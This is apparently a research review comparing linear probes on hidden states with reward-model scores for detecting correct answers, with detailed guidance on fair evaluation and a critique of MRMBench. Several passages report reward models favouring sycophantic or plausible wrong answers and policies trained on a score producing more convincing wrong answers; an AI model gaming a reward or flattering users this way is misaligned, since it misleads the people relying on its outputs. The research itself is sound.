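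*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) also finds that these models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and attributes part of the problem to the training data. A wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first decisive error, so correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even in failed solutions. A model trained on such data can reach a low loss while accepting too many incorrect steps. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes current process reward models as mainly "fluency detectors". That seems too strong for a model with an F1 of 78 on ProcessBench, which it could hardly reach by judging fluency alone. But the description concerns weaknesses that appear when someone optimises against the score, and ordinary test errors may not reveal them.

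The training data makes a large difference. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trained two versions of the same Llama 3.1 8B reward model with the same method. The version trained on general preference data averaged an F1 of 23.7 on ProcessBench, and the version trained on mathematical solutions labelled by their final answer averaged 44.9. The subject matter changed along with the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. It does show that a model of this size can learn to find considerably more errors than it learned to find from preference data.

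### Confidence, agreement and convincing explanations

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that reward models learn from annotators to prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. It does not test this experimentally. It cites the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, which only indirectly support a claim about hedged and confident answers.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and preference models sometimes favoured a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models trained on a widely used collection of preference data. It used 100 questions written for the study, each expressing an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and compared ordinary responses with more agreeable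 versions. The reward models favoured agreeable responses about as much as people did, so they had learned their annotators' preference fairly accurately. They departed further from human judgement on responses that were vague or full of technical terms. Questions of taste have no correct answer, so the agreement result doesn't show how often reward models prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

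High benchmark scores don't rule out such problems. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tested two Skywork-Reward-V2 models that ranked at the top of RewardBench 2. The prompts contained hints, and some responses copied the hinted answer and added plausible reasoning for it. The reward models tended to give coherent reasoning higher scores, whether or not the response had used it to reach its answer. A warning in words about this shortcut shifted their scores towards responses that had reached the right answer without the hint, while a numerical warning worked less well. However, many of the shortcut responses were correct because the hint was right, and favouring those is a failure to detect unfaithful reasoning, not a preference for wrong answers.

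Even rewards designed for factual accuracy can measure something else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several training methods and found that their rewards credited length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that benchmarks measure. The FactGRPO reward, for example, rises with the number of filler claims in a response because its factuality term outweighs its relevance term. Some of these rewards don't come from a learned reward model, so the problem isn't specific to reward heads.

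### When plausible answers are usually correct

Scores sometimes respond to errors. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trained a reward model on Qwen3-32B with two additional loss terms so that its output at every token predicts the final score, which lets researchers follow the score through an answer. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the answer "Rome" received the highest final score. Adding "also known as The City of Love", which is false, lowered the score. But adding "also known as The Eternal City", which is true, also lowered it at first, and it only partly recovered. Some of the fall therefore reflects a preference for short answers, and only the difference between the scores for the two additions can reflect the error.

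Another example in the same paper is an answer that lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The score falls sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct. An ordinary reward model's outputs at intermediate tokens are too noisy to read this way. These are single examples from a specially trained model, and a large language model can easily check both answers.

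A larger experiment suggests that a judgement about something other than correctness can still track it closely. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a strong language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read answers by a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers asked it whether it had written each answer itself, or, for database queries, whether it would plausibly have done so. They then asked it separately whether the answer was correct. DeepSeek served here as a prompted judge, not as a reward model with a scalar head. The table shows how well each judgement separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC:

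| Task | "Did I write this?" | "Is this correct?" |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| KodCode (programming) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Spider (database queries) | 0.88 | 0.87 |

On programming and database queries, asking about authorship worked about as well as asking about correctness. To test whether surface style could explain this, the researchers controlled for 22 features such as length and formatting. The authorship judgement still correlated with correctness, at 0.16 to 0.40 depending on the task.

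They also took 100 correct answers per task and made each one wrong with a small edit, such as changing the final number or swapping a plus for a minus. On average, this divided the probability that DeepSeek claimed the answer by about 3.5 on CommonsenseQA and 72 on Spider. Adding a neutral heading changed the probability by a factor of about two. In the reasoning and mathematics tasks, though, the edit left the working intact, so the final answer contradicted it. DeepSeek could have rejected those answers as inconsistent without checking whether they were right.

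The close match depends on which model wrote the answers. DeepSeek solved between 67% and 96% of the test problems, while the small model solved between 39% and 58%. An answer that resembled DeepSeek's was therefore likely to be right, and the wrong answers came from the small model, which initially had no incentive to make them convincing.

Plausible answers tend to be correct when errors are easy to see, as with off-topic answers, mistakes about well-known facts and results that contradict their own working. They are more often wrong when finding the error takes calculation or specialist knowledge, or when a wrong answer was made to look right. Training a model on a score can make its errors harder to spot. When the researchers used DeepSeek's authorship judgement as a reward, the small model became more accurate on all four tasks, but its wrong answers also became more convincing. On Spider,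 the average probability that DeepSeek gave to wrong queries rose from 0.36–0.40 in the first pass through the training data to 0.47–0.49 in the second, while for correct queries it stayed near 0.95.

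## How to compare a probe with a reward score fairly

A probe can appear to beat a reward score that makes no mistakes. Suppose that a reward model scores one right and one wrong answer to each of two questions:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |

The right answer scores higher than the wrong one on both questions, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. AUROC over all four answers compares each right answer with each wrong one, including answers to different questions. The right answer to the second question scores 1 and the wrong answer to the first scores 4, so one of the four comparisons is ranked incorrectly and AUROC is 0.75. A probe that outputs 0.9 for both right answers and 0.1 for both wrong ones has an AUROC of 1. A researcher who compared the two AUROCs would conclude that the score ignores something in the hidden states, even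 though it ranks the right answer above the wrong one on both questions.

### Offsets between questions

Adding the same offset to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so training doesn't determine the 4-point difference between the two questions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this because it combines several reward models, and the median of their scores means little if each model has its own offsets. It adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. If each right answer in the example keeps its one-point lead, the penalty is smallest when the right answers score 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, which raises AUROC to 1.

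Reward models trained on ratings of single answers don't have this ambiguity. Comparing answers to different prompts could also remove it, because those comparisons would constrain the difference between the prompts' offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons.

With many questions, offsets can lower AUROC more than they did in the example. If the right answer leads by one point on every question and the offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, AUROC falls to about 0.64 while pairwise accuracy stays at 100%.

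Real offsets contain some information, though. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) took six open reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which leaves the ranking within a prompt unchanged. It then pooled answers to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. On HelpSteer, where annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, the subtraction lowered the average rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, half of the kept answers changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.71, compared with 3.24 for those they replaced. On a benchmark where a program checks whether answers follow their instructions, the share of kept answers that did so fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

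Pooled AUROC depends both on how well a probe or reward model ranks answers to the same question and on how well it recognises which questions have better answers. Pairwise accuracy measures only the ranking of answers to the same question, which is what matters for best-of-N. Recognising which questions have better answers matters when developers filter a dataset that covers many prompts.

### When question difficulty helps the probe

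Pooling answers across questions can also make a probe look better than it is. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a confidence measure that assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of the sampled answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. The measure's AUROC over all answers is 0.90, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question. If every question instead has one right and one wrong answer, the AUROC drops to 0.5.

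Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made both kinds of comparison on Ouro-RLTT, an ordinary language model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer, and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. The table compares it with baselines that don't use hidden states:

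| Comparison | Probe | Baseline | What the baseline used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across questions, first set | 0.758 | 0.515 | Token confidence |
| Across questions, second set | 0.683 | 0.681 | Token confidence and question features |
| Within questions, second set | 0.74 | 0.52 | Token confidence and question features |

The probe beats the baseline by a wide margin in the first row, where the baseline included no information about difficulty. For the second set, of 1,164 questions with deeper proofs, Kirin added six question features to the baseline, such as proof depth and prompt length, and it then did about as well as the probe. Combining the probe and the baseline raised AUROC by 0.053, with an interval that just included zero.

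In the last row, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the probe had picked up something in addition to the question's difficulty. But a classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens got 75%, so this comparison doesn't show that the hidden states were necessary.

Kirin also found that the probe's success depended on when the model committed to an answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe correctly ranked 76% of those in which the wrong answer came sooner, but only 52% of the rest. On GSM8K, it correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with chance.

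The two measures may differ less for other signals. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a certainty score on five ordinary language models. For four of them, the score separated right from wrong answers better across questions than within them. The averages were 0.67 and 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build the comparison within questions into a formal definition. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of right answers and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function $S$ has a knowledge score equal to the share of right–wrong pairs that it ranks correctly:

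$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,w)]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. Averaging over all questions gives $K(S)$. External scoring functions may use only the model's output probabilities, while internal ones may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function $T$ beats every function in the set $E$ of external ones by a margin $\Delta$:

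$$K(T) > \max_{S \in E} K(S) + \Delta$$

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses that shares its name with a BMW engine. The two right and four wrong candidate answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would generate it ranked three pairs correctly. Scoring by the probability that the model would say yes when asked whether the answer was correct ranked five correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

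Gekhman and colleagues tested three ordinary language models on about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe beat the best of three external functions for every model and every type of question. Its $K$ was 40% higher on average, with gains from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. A bad offset or threshold can't explain this gap, because $K$ depends only on the order of answers to the same question. However, the probe had learned from 2,000 questions with correctness labels and the external functions had not, so some of the gap may come from the labels.

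Gekhman and colleagues also chose the training answers to keep the probe from learning how hard a question is. If a researcher collects a model's answers and labels them, most right answers come from questions the model can answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't. A probe trained on them could learn to recognise questions the model can answer rather than answers that are right. To avoid this, they used one right and one wrong answer to the same question, mostly from questions the model could answer. They didn't test how much this choice mattered.

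#### Applying the definition to reward models

A reward model has only one output, the score $r$, so the set of external functions is much smaller. Adding an offset to all the scores for a question leaves $K$ unchanged. Reversing the sign turns $K(r)$ into $1 - K(r)$ if there are no ties, so the set should include $-r$ in case the head scores correct answers lower. It should also include simple corrections that use the visible text, such as $r - \lambda \ell$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\lambda$ comes from the training questions. If a probe beats the raw score but not the length-corrected one, developers can match the probe without looking inside the model.

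The four answers used earlier to illustrate plausibility can show a real gap between the probe and the score. The right answers scored 1.6 and 3.4, and the wrong ones 2.7 and 0.9. If all four answer the same question, the score ranks three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, so $K(r)$ is 0.75, while the probe that reads only correctness has a $K$ of 1. The AUROC over the four answers is also 0.75, as in the offset example, but here no offset can raise it because the misranked answers belong to the same question.

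### A sequence of comparisons

A single figure for the gap combines several possible causes. The steps below separate them, provided that every step uses the same held-out pairs:

| Step | What ranks the answers | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The raw score | Chance | How well the score works as it stands |
| 2 | The score with a new offset or threshold | Step 1 | Poor calibration |
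| 3 | A new linear head on the same last state | Step 2 | The old head's weights, plus the effect of correctness labels |
| 4 | A probe on any layer | Step 3 | Information that the last state has lost or made harder to read |
| 5 | The same probe on the base model | Step 4 | What reward training added or removed |
| 6 | A classifier on surface features such as length | Steps 3 and 4 | What the hidden states add to the visible text |
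| 7 | A probe that learned from shuffled labels | Chance | Faults in the test itself |

Suppose the raw score has a pooled AUROC of 0.65 and the best probe has 0.85. If subtracting each question's offset raises the score's AUROC to 0.80 and leaves the probe's at 0.85, the offsets accounted for three quarters of the gap. If a new head trained on the last hidden state reaches 0.84, most of the remaining gap comes from the old head's weights or from the labels used to train the new one, and earlier layers contribute almost nothing.

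Some details can bias the result:

- **Offsets.** Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate each prompt's offset from separately sampled answers, so that no test answer affects its own baseline. If step 2 changes only the offset, pairwise accuracy can't move, which makes a useful check on the code.
- **The new head.** Fitting it to pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss keeps the training method the same as for the original head. Kirin's version for ranking answers, $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$ with no constant, also can't favour whichever answer comes first. An earlier scorer of Kirin's had learned to do exactly that, because the better answer always came first in the test.
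- **The choice of layer.** Trying 32 layers and reporting the best test result favours the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* avoids this by choosing the layer within the training data, separately for each of 50 splits. No single layer won in more than 16 of them.
- **The unit of sampling.** The data should be split by question, as for any probe, and confidence intervals should come from resampling questions as well. With 73 pairs from 43 questions, Kirin's 74% has an interval from 64% to 83%.

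For step 5, a researcher can fit a new probe to the base model or apply one probe unchanged to both models. Fitting separate probes tests whether each model contains the information, and sharing one tests whether the information lies in the same direction in both. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses both methods on ordinary language models, before and after reinforcement learning. Its probe classifies a problem as having a derivable answer when the probe's output is positive. Across ten runs from one base model, the old probe's average output after training was between +2 and +13 for underivable problems, which is on the wrong side of the cutoff. The average for derivable problems was higher, between +22 and +27, so the probe still separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Accuracy at the old cutoff would have wrongly suggested that training had destroyed the information.

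### A model that answered yes every time

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how much of an apparent gap can be due to a threshold. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small ordinary language model, whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made the other half invalid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964.

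The yes–no margin is the model's output for "yes" minus its output for "no" just before it picks a word. Like a reward score, it is a weighted sum of the last hidden state. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information the probe found was already in the output. But the model answered yes every time because the margin was positive for every conclusion, on average 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to no. Replacing the cutoff at zero with a single fitted threshold raised accuracy to 81%.

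Larger models had almost no gap left to explain. The accuracies here come from forcing the model to choose between yes and no:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3 | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2 |

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be uninformative. If the margin ranks well, the threshold is wrong and can be adjusted. If only the probe ranks well, the model computes the verdict but its output doesn't reflect it. If neither ranks well, a linear probe has nothing to recover. They also found that when the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, meaning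 it ranked almost every pair backwards. Changing the margin's sign can fix this, but a new threshold can't.

A reward model's score can replace the margin in this test. The threshold matters when developers accept or reject single answers, or single steps with a process reward model, but it doesn't affect best-of-N. Comparing a probe's AUROC with a reward model's accuracy at a fixed threshold would repeat the mistake of comparing 0.964 with 50%.

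The 0.6B model already answered yes almost every time before instruction tuning, with a margin AUROC of 0.91, so human preference training didn't cause the problem. Without a test of the base model, a reader could easily have blamed the later training.

### Surface features and control labels

A probe may do well because wrong answers look different from correct ones. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write conclusions, and compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as length and format. For the 4B model, under the strict definition of correctness, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the form of the text made correctness easy to detect. A reward model benchmark with carelessly written wrong answers would have the same problem.

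A related control runs the model again with part of the input missing. In the yes–no task, the probe's AUROC was 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 with premises from another problem and 0.817 with none. Much of its success therefore came from how plausible the conclusion was on its own. The contribution varied with the type of error:

| Edit that made the conclusion invalid | With premises | Without premises |
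|---|---|---|
| Swapping who does what to whom | 0.915 | 0.592 |
| Adding a negation | 0.994 | 0.933 |

A negated conclusion usually sounds odd, so the probe hardly needed the premises to detect it. A swapped conclusion uses the same words and sounds just as natural. The equivalent test for a reward model removes or replaces the question, then checks both the score, as Xu and colleagues did, and the probe.

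Researchers can also remove a surface feature from the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses a probe to predict, before an ordinary language model writes a program, whether the program will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, and it fell only to 0.842 after the linear effect of prompt length was subtracted from every coordinate. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. This rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but the probe could still succeed by detecting hard tasks, because the dataset has only one program per task.

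Random labels test whether a probe can score well even when there is no real pattern to find. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed training a second probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them, and reporting how much better the real probe does, a difference called selectivity. For pairs of answers, a researcher could toss a coin for each question to decide which answer to label as correct. The control probe should then get about 50% on new questions. If pairs from the same question appear in both the training and test data, the probe can memorise the coin toss and score higher.

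Shuffling labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found that success depended partly on how far along a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from, so it shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position. With a reward model, shuffling labels within each subject would show whether a probe merely recognises the subjects in which most answers are right.

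Control probes can score above chance. In a separate test of picking the best of several finished answers, Kirin's shuffled-label probes were right 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%. Kirin did not find the cause and compared each probe with its own control instead of with chance. One early-layer probe with 40% accuracy was only 6 points better than its control.

If a probe finds nothing, the researcher also needs evidence that the probe could have found something. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) includes random noise, shuffled labels, and a feature that encodes the outcome directly. A procedure that misses that feature can't support a negative result.

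### Whether the probe wins because of its labels

The main objection to a probe–score gap is that the probe was trained on correctness labels and the reward head was not. The probe might beat the reward head because the hidden state already separated right answers from wrong ones, or because the probe learned from the labels to combine weak clues that happen to work on that dataset. Either would produce the same improvement at step 3.

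Suppose a classifier on surface features and a probe on the base model learn from the same labelled pairs as the reward-model probe. If both do much worse, labels alone can't explain that probe's lead over the reward score. The number of labels matters too. Gekhman and colleagues found that 1,000 training questions worked nearly as well as 2,000. A probe that needs few examples is probably using information the model has already organised, though it could also learn a simple surface clue from few examples.

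Transfer is a stronger test. Researchers could train the probe on mathematics and programming, then test it on medicine, where it had no correctness labels. They could also keep the subject the same and change the type of error, training on arithmetic slips and testing on misread questions. Clues specific to the training data should stop working, so a probe that relied on them should lose its lead. The reward head's preference data may have covered all of these subjects, which would give it an advantage. If the probe still wins, that is good evidence that the hidden state contains a general signal of correctness that the score underuses.

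The existing studies of ordinary language models pass only part of this test. Villuri and colleagues tested their probe on each of 30 logical structures after training it on the other 29, and its AUROC was at least 0.90 every time. But 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions in the main test came from reversing a statement's polarity, so the training data included many examples of the most common error. Gekhman and colleagues tested their probe on new facts, but these involved the same four relations as the training facts, such as who wrote a book or who married whom.

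A probe's failure to transfer to a new subject is harder to interpret. A model could encode errors in arithmetic and errors about medicine in different directions, so a probe fitted to one would miss the other. Fitting a second probe to the new subject would distinguish this from the model not encoding errors in that subject at all, but it requires labels from that subject.

Testing a probe on new problems also doesn't protect against bad labels. In the writing task, Villuri and colleagues first labelled answers by whether they contained the right keywords, which depends partly on how long and complete an answer is. Probes trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.856 on new problems, but a classifier using the ten surface features reached 0.870. When two language models judged the answers more carefully, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. The probes did well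 on new problems because the training and test labels contained the same shortcut, and only the comparison with the surface classifier revealed this.

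## What probes find about correctness and truth in reward models

MRMBench, which Huo and colleagues published at AAAI in March 2026, is the fullest attempt to probe reward models for correctness. It covers 35 open models, most of them reward models. Many of its probes are at least 70% accurate on correctness, but a probe that gave every answer the same label would probably do about as well.

### How MRMBench tests for correctness

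MRMBench has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, Huo and colleagues fit a linear probe to the top layer's hidden state at the last token. They train the correctness probe in a single pass over 12,996 labelled answers, only about 100 updates, and test its accuracy on 1,038 other answers.

The correctness labels are HelpSteer's annotator ratings, from 0 to 4. The two-class version of the task counts ratings of 0 to 2 as incorrect and 3 or 4 as correct. The three-class version counts a 3 as partially correct. The scale also measures completeness, since an answer gets a 4 only if it leaves out no necessary detail. One answer in the incorrect class lists ten human senses, including emotion, memory and language.

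These are some of the accuracies on correctness, in per cent:

| Model | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 69.4 | 46.5 |
| QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | 70.3 | 49.3 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 72.7 | 50.0 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 75.6 | 52.1 |
| URM-LLaMA-3-8B | 77.2 | 52.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 74.5 | 28.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 27.2 |

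The last two URM and Gemma rows contain the highest and lowest three-class results in the whole benchmark, 52.3% and 27.2%.

Huo and colleagues describe their baselines in two conflicting ways. The main text calls them reward models trained on preference data, but a caption in the appendix says they had no such training. The caption fits better with the baselines' purpose, which is to show what large-scale preference training adds.

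### What a constant answer would score

Probes on RM-Mistral-7B, RM-Gemma-2B and a third reward model built on OpenLLaMA all score exactly 74.5% on the two-class task. Three unrelated models are unlikely to match by chance, but they would match if 74.5% of the test answers were correct and the probes labelled every answer as correct. Huo and colleagues give class counts only for the training data, where 60% of answers are correct, so the 74.5% proportion for the test data is an inference.

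Other repeated values support this explanation. For coherence, the top class contains the same answers in both versions of the task, so always choosing it should give the same accuracy in both, and 72.6% does recur in both. For correctness, the three-class version splits the correct answers into two groups, and the accuracies that recur there, about 47% and 27%, sum to almost 74.5%.

If the inference is right, a constant answer would score higher than GPM (72.6%), QRM (70.3%) and the baseline (69.4%). Only the two URM models do better than a constant answer, and the larger of their leads, 2.7 points, is about the margin of error for a test of this size. Constant answers on all six of the benchmark's tasks would average about 74.4%, compared with 75.2% for the baseline and 79.6% for GPM, whose lead comes almost entirely from harmlessness.

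A probe can separate right answers from wrong ones and still have an accuracy below 74.5%. For example, a probe that correctly labels 70% of each group has an accuracy of 70%. GPM's 72.6% could come from a probe that doesn't separate the groups at all, or from one that rejects every wrong answer and accepts 63% of the right ones. The probes were trained on data with a larger share of incorrect answers than the test seems to contain, so their cutoffs may be too strict. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it would show whether GPM's probe separates the groups.

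The three-class results are a little more informative. Always choosing the most common class would score about 47%, and the best models reach 50% to 52%. The very low results probably reflect badly fitted probes. An accuracy of 27% is about what a probe would get by labelling every answer partially correct. That class is the rarest in the training data, so a probe that had learned even the class frequencies would not give every answer that label.

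Huo and colleagues also probed four layers in each of GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPM-Gemma-2B, and the top layer gave the best results. This suggests that the reward models don't lose much of the information before it reaches the head. But if accuracy partly reflects how often a probe picks the more common class, comparing layers has the same weakness as comparing models.

### The missing comparison between probe and score

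MRMBench doesn't compare each probe with the same model's score on the same answers, so it can't measure how much better a probe identifies correct answers than the score does. It also doesn't compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so a probe could gain accuracy by detecting how hard the question is. Its labels record annotators' judgments, so a wrong answer that convinced them counts as correct, and a probe that detected the error would lose accuracy.

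Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results include some of the same reward models, or close versions of them. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B has the second-best correctness probe in MRMBench, but its scores were the least accurate on factuality of the five models in the earlier table. QRM-Gemma-2-27B did much better on factuality, but its probe reaches only 72.3%. The best correctness probe in MRMBench belongs to URM-LLaMA-3-8B, which scored the polished wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat above the right one.

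We would expect this pattern if the URM models encode correctness and their heads underuse it. It could also arise because the two benchmarks use different questions, labels and measures, and because the probe accuracies differ by only a few points.

No published study, including those on process reward models, appears to compare how well a probe and the score from the same reward model distinguish right answers from plausible wrong ones. Researchers could fill this gap by collecting questions that each have a checked right answer and an equally convincing wrong one, then recording a reward model's score and hidden states for both answers. They would then compare how often the score, a refitted linear head, a probe on the base model and a classifier on surface features rank the right answer higher on held-out questions.

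*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) uses a reward model's hidden states as well as its score during training, but those states could be useful without encoding whether an answer is correct.

For process reward models, the closest evidence comes from changing how they are trained. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95% of correct reasoning steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. It attributes this to a large imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, a public dataset, 73% of the steps are correct, although only 14% of the complete solutions are.

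Standard training treats each step separately. The paper's alternative, PRISM, trains on pairs of correct and incorrect steps that continue the same partial solution. It creates more incorrect steps by moving a later step of the solution too early. These are hard to reject because they may be true and relevant, but they don't yet follow from the steps before them. Without new human labels, PRISM lowered the share of incorrect steps accepted to 47% and improved a combined measure of accuracy on correct and incorrect steps.

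A model could therefore learn more from the existing labels than it did in standard training. These results cover only outputs, so they don't show whether the original model's hidden states already separated the steps. Freezing the original model and refitting only its head on the PRISM pairs would help test this.

### Probe accuracy and the models trained on the score

Huo and colleagues also tested whether reward models with better probes produce better chatbots. They made ten reward models by training each of two Llama models on five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model with PPO. For each property, GPT-4 compared the language model's responses from before and after this training. For correctness, it chose the more correct of the two responses.

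Across ten reward models, the correlation between probe accuracy and win rate was above 0.8 for every property. Huo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between average probe accuracy on MRMBench and overall win rate, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2. Ten models are too few to establish that MRMBench predicts win rate better than RM-Bench, because with ten points a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95.

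PPO used only the score, so the chatbots could not benefit from information that the head ignored. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that more preference data and a larger Llama model improve the hidden states and the head together. To find out whether the probe adds anything, researchers would need to compare reward models whose scores are equally accurate but whose probes differ in accuracy. The correctness win rates also rely on GPT-4 as the judge. Huo and colleagues checked 200 prompts with human annotators, but only for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

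### ArmoRM's separate correctness output

Unusually for a reward model, ArmoRM already contains something close to a correctness probe. It has 19 outputs, each trained to predict one kind of rating, including HelpSteer's correctness rating. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes fitting these outputs by linear regression on the saved hidden states of a frozen network, a step it calls linear probing.

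A small second network then combines the outputs. It reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each output, so that a question about safety can give more weight to safety ratings, for example. Leaving aside a correction for verbosity, the combined score is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i(x, y)$$

where $r_i$ is one of the outputs and $g_i$ is its weight. The weights depend on the prompt $x$ but not on the answer $y$. For two answers to the same prompt, ArmoRM therefore behaves like an ordinary reward model with a single linear head.

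The correctness output can favour one answer while the combined score favours the other, if outputs with larger weights also favour the other. The probe and head disagree in the same way in the two-coordinate example.

When ArmoRM's correctness output and overall score disagree, the correctness output could be wrong. It learned from human ratings, so it may repeat the annotators' mistakes. If the hidden state records correctness imperfectly, the regression that fits this output will also give some weight to plausibility. No published study appears to measure how often the output and the score disagree on answers with checked labels, or which is right when they do. The experiment would take little compute, because ArmoRM produces both numbers in one pass. If the correctness output did better on plausible wrong answers, developers could improve the score by giving that output more weight, without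 retraining the underlying network.

Comparing ArmoRM with another reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1, also indicates how noisy MRMBench is. Their accuracies match on all six three-class tasks, which suggests that they share the same frozen network, but on two-class helpfulness ArmoRM scores 67.5% and FsfairX 66.0%. If their hidden states are identical, this 1.5-point difference must come from fitting the probes. It is larger than the 0.9 points by which QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 beats its baseline on correctness.

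### How far a truth probe transfers

Research on factual truth has produced clearer results, but for ordinary language models rather than reward models. A linear probe trained on true and false statements learns a weight vector that researchers often call a truth direction. If a model had one such direction for all subjects, a probe trained on simple facts could also find errors in proofs or programs, which would make a correctness probe for reward models much easier to build.

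In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested this idea on four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. Their factual statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. Their arithmetic statements used one, two or three operations, and the false results were off by at most 10. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer and tested it on the other tasks.

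At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some probes transferred much better than others:

| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with one operation | Simple, negated and paired facts | 0.96 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic with two operations | Arithmetic with three operations | below 0.65 |

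A probe trained on arithmetic can work on facts about cities, but one trained on a short list of cities almost fails on a longer list. A probe trained on the longer lists reaches 0.82, so the model does hold some information about them. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can handle two cities by checking each fact, without counting. Longer statements also require more steps, so length may explain part of the difference.

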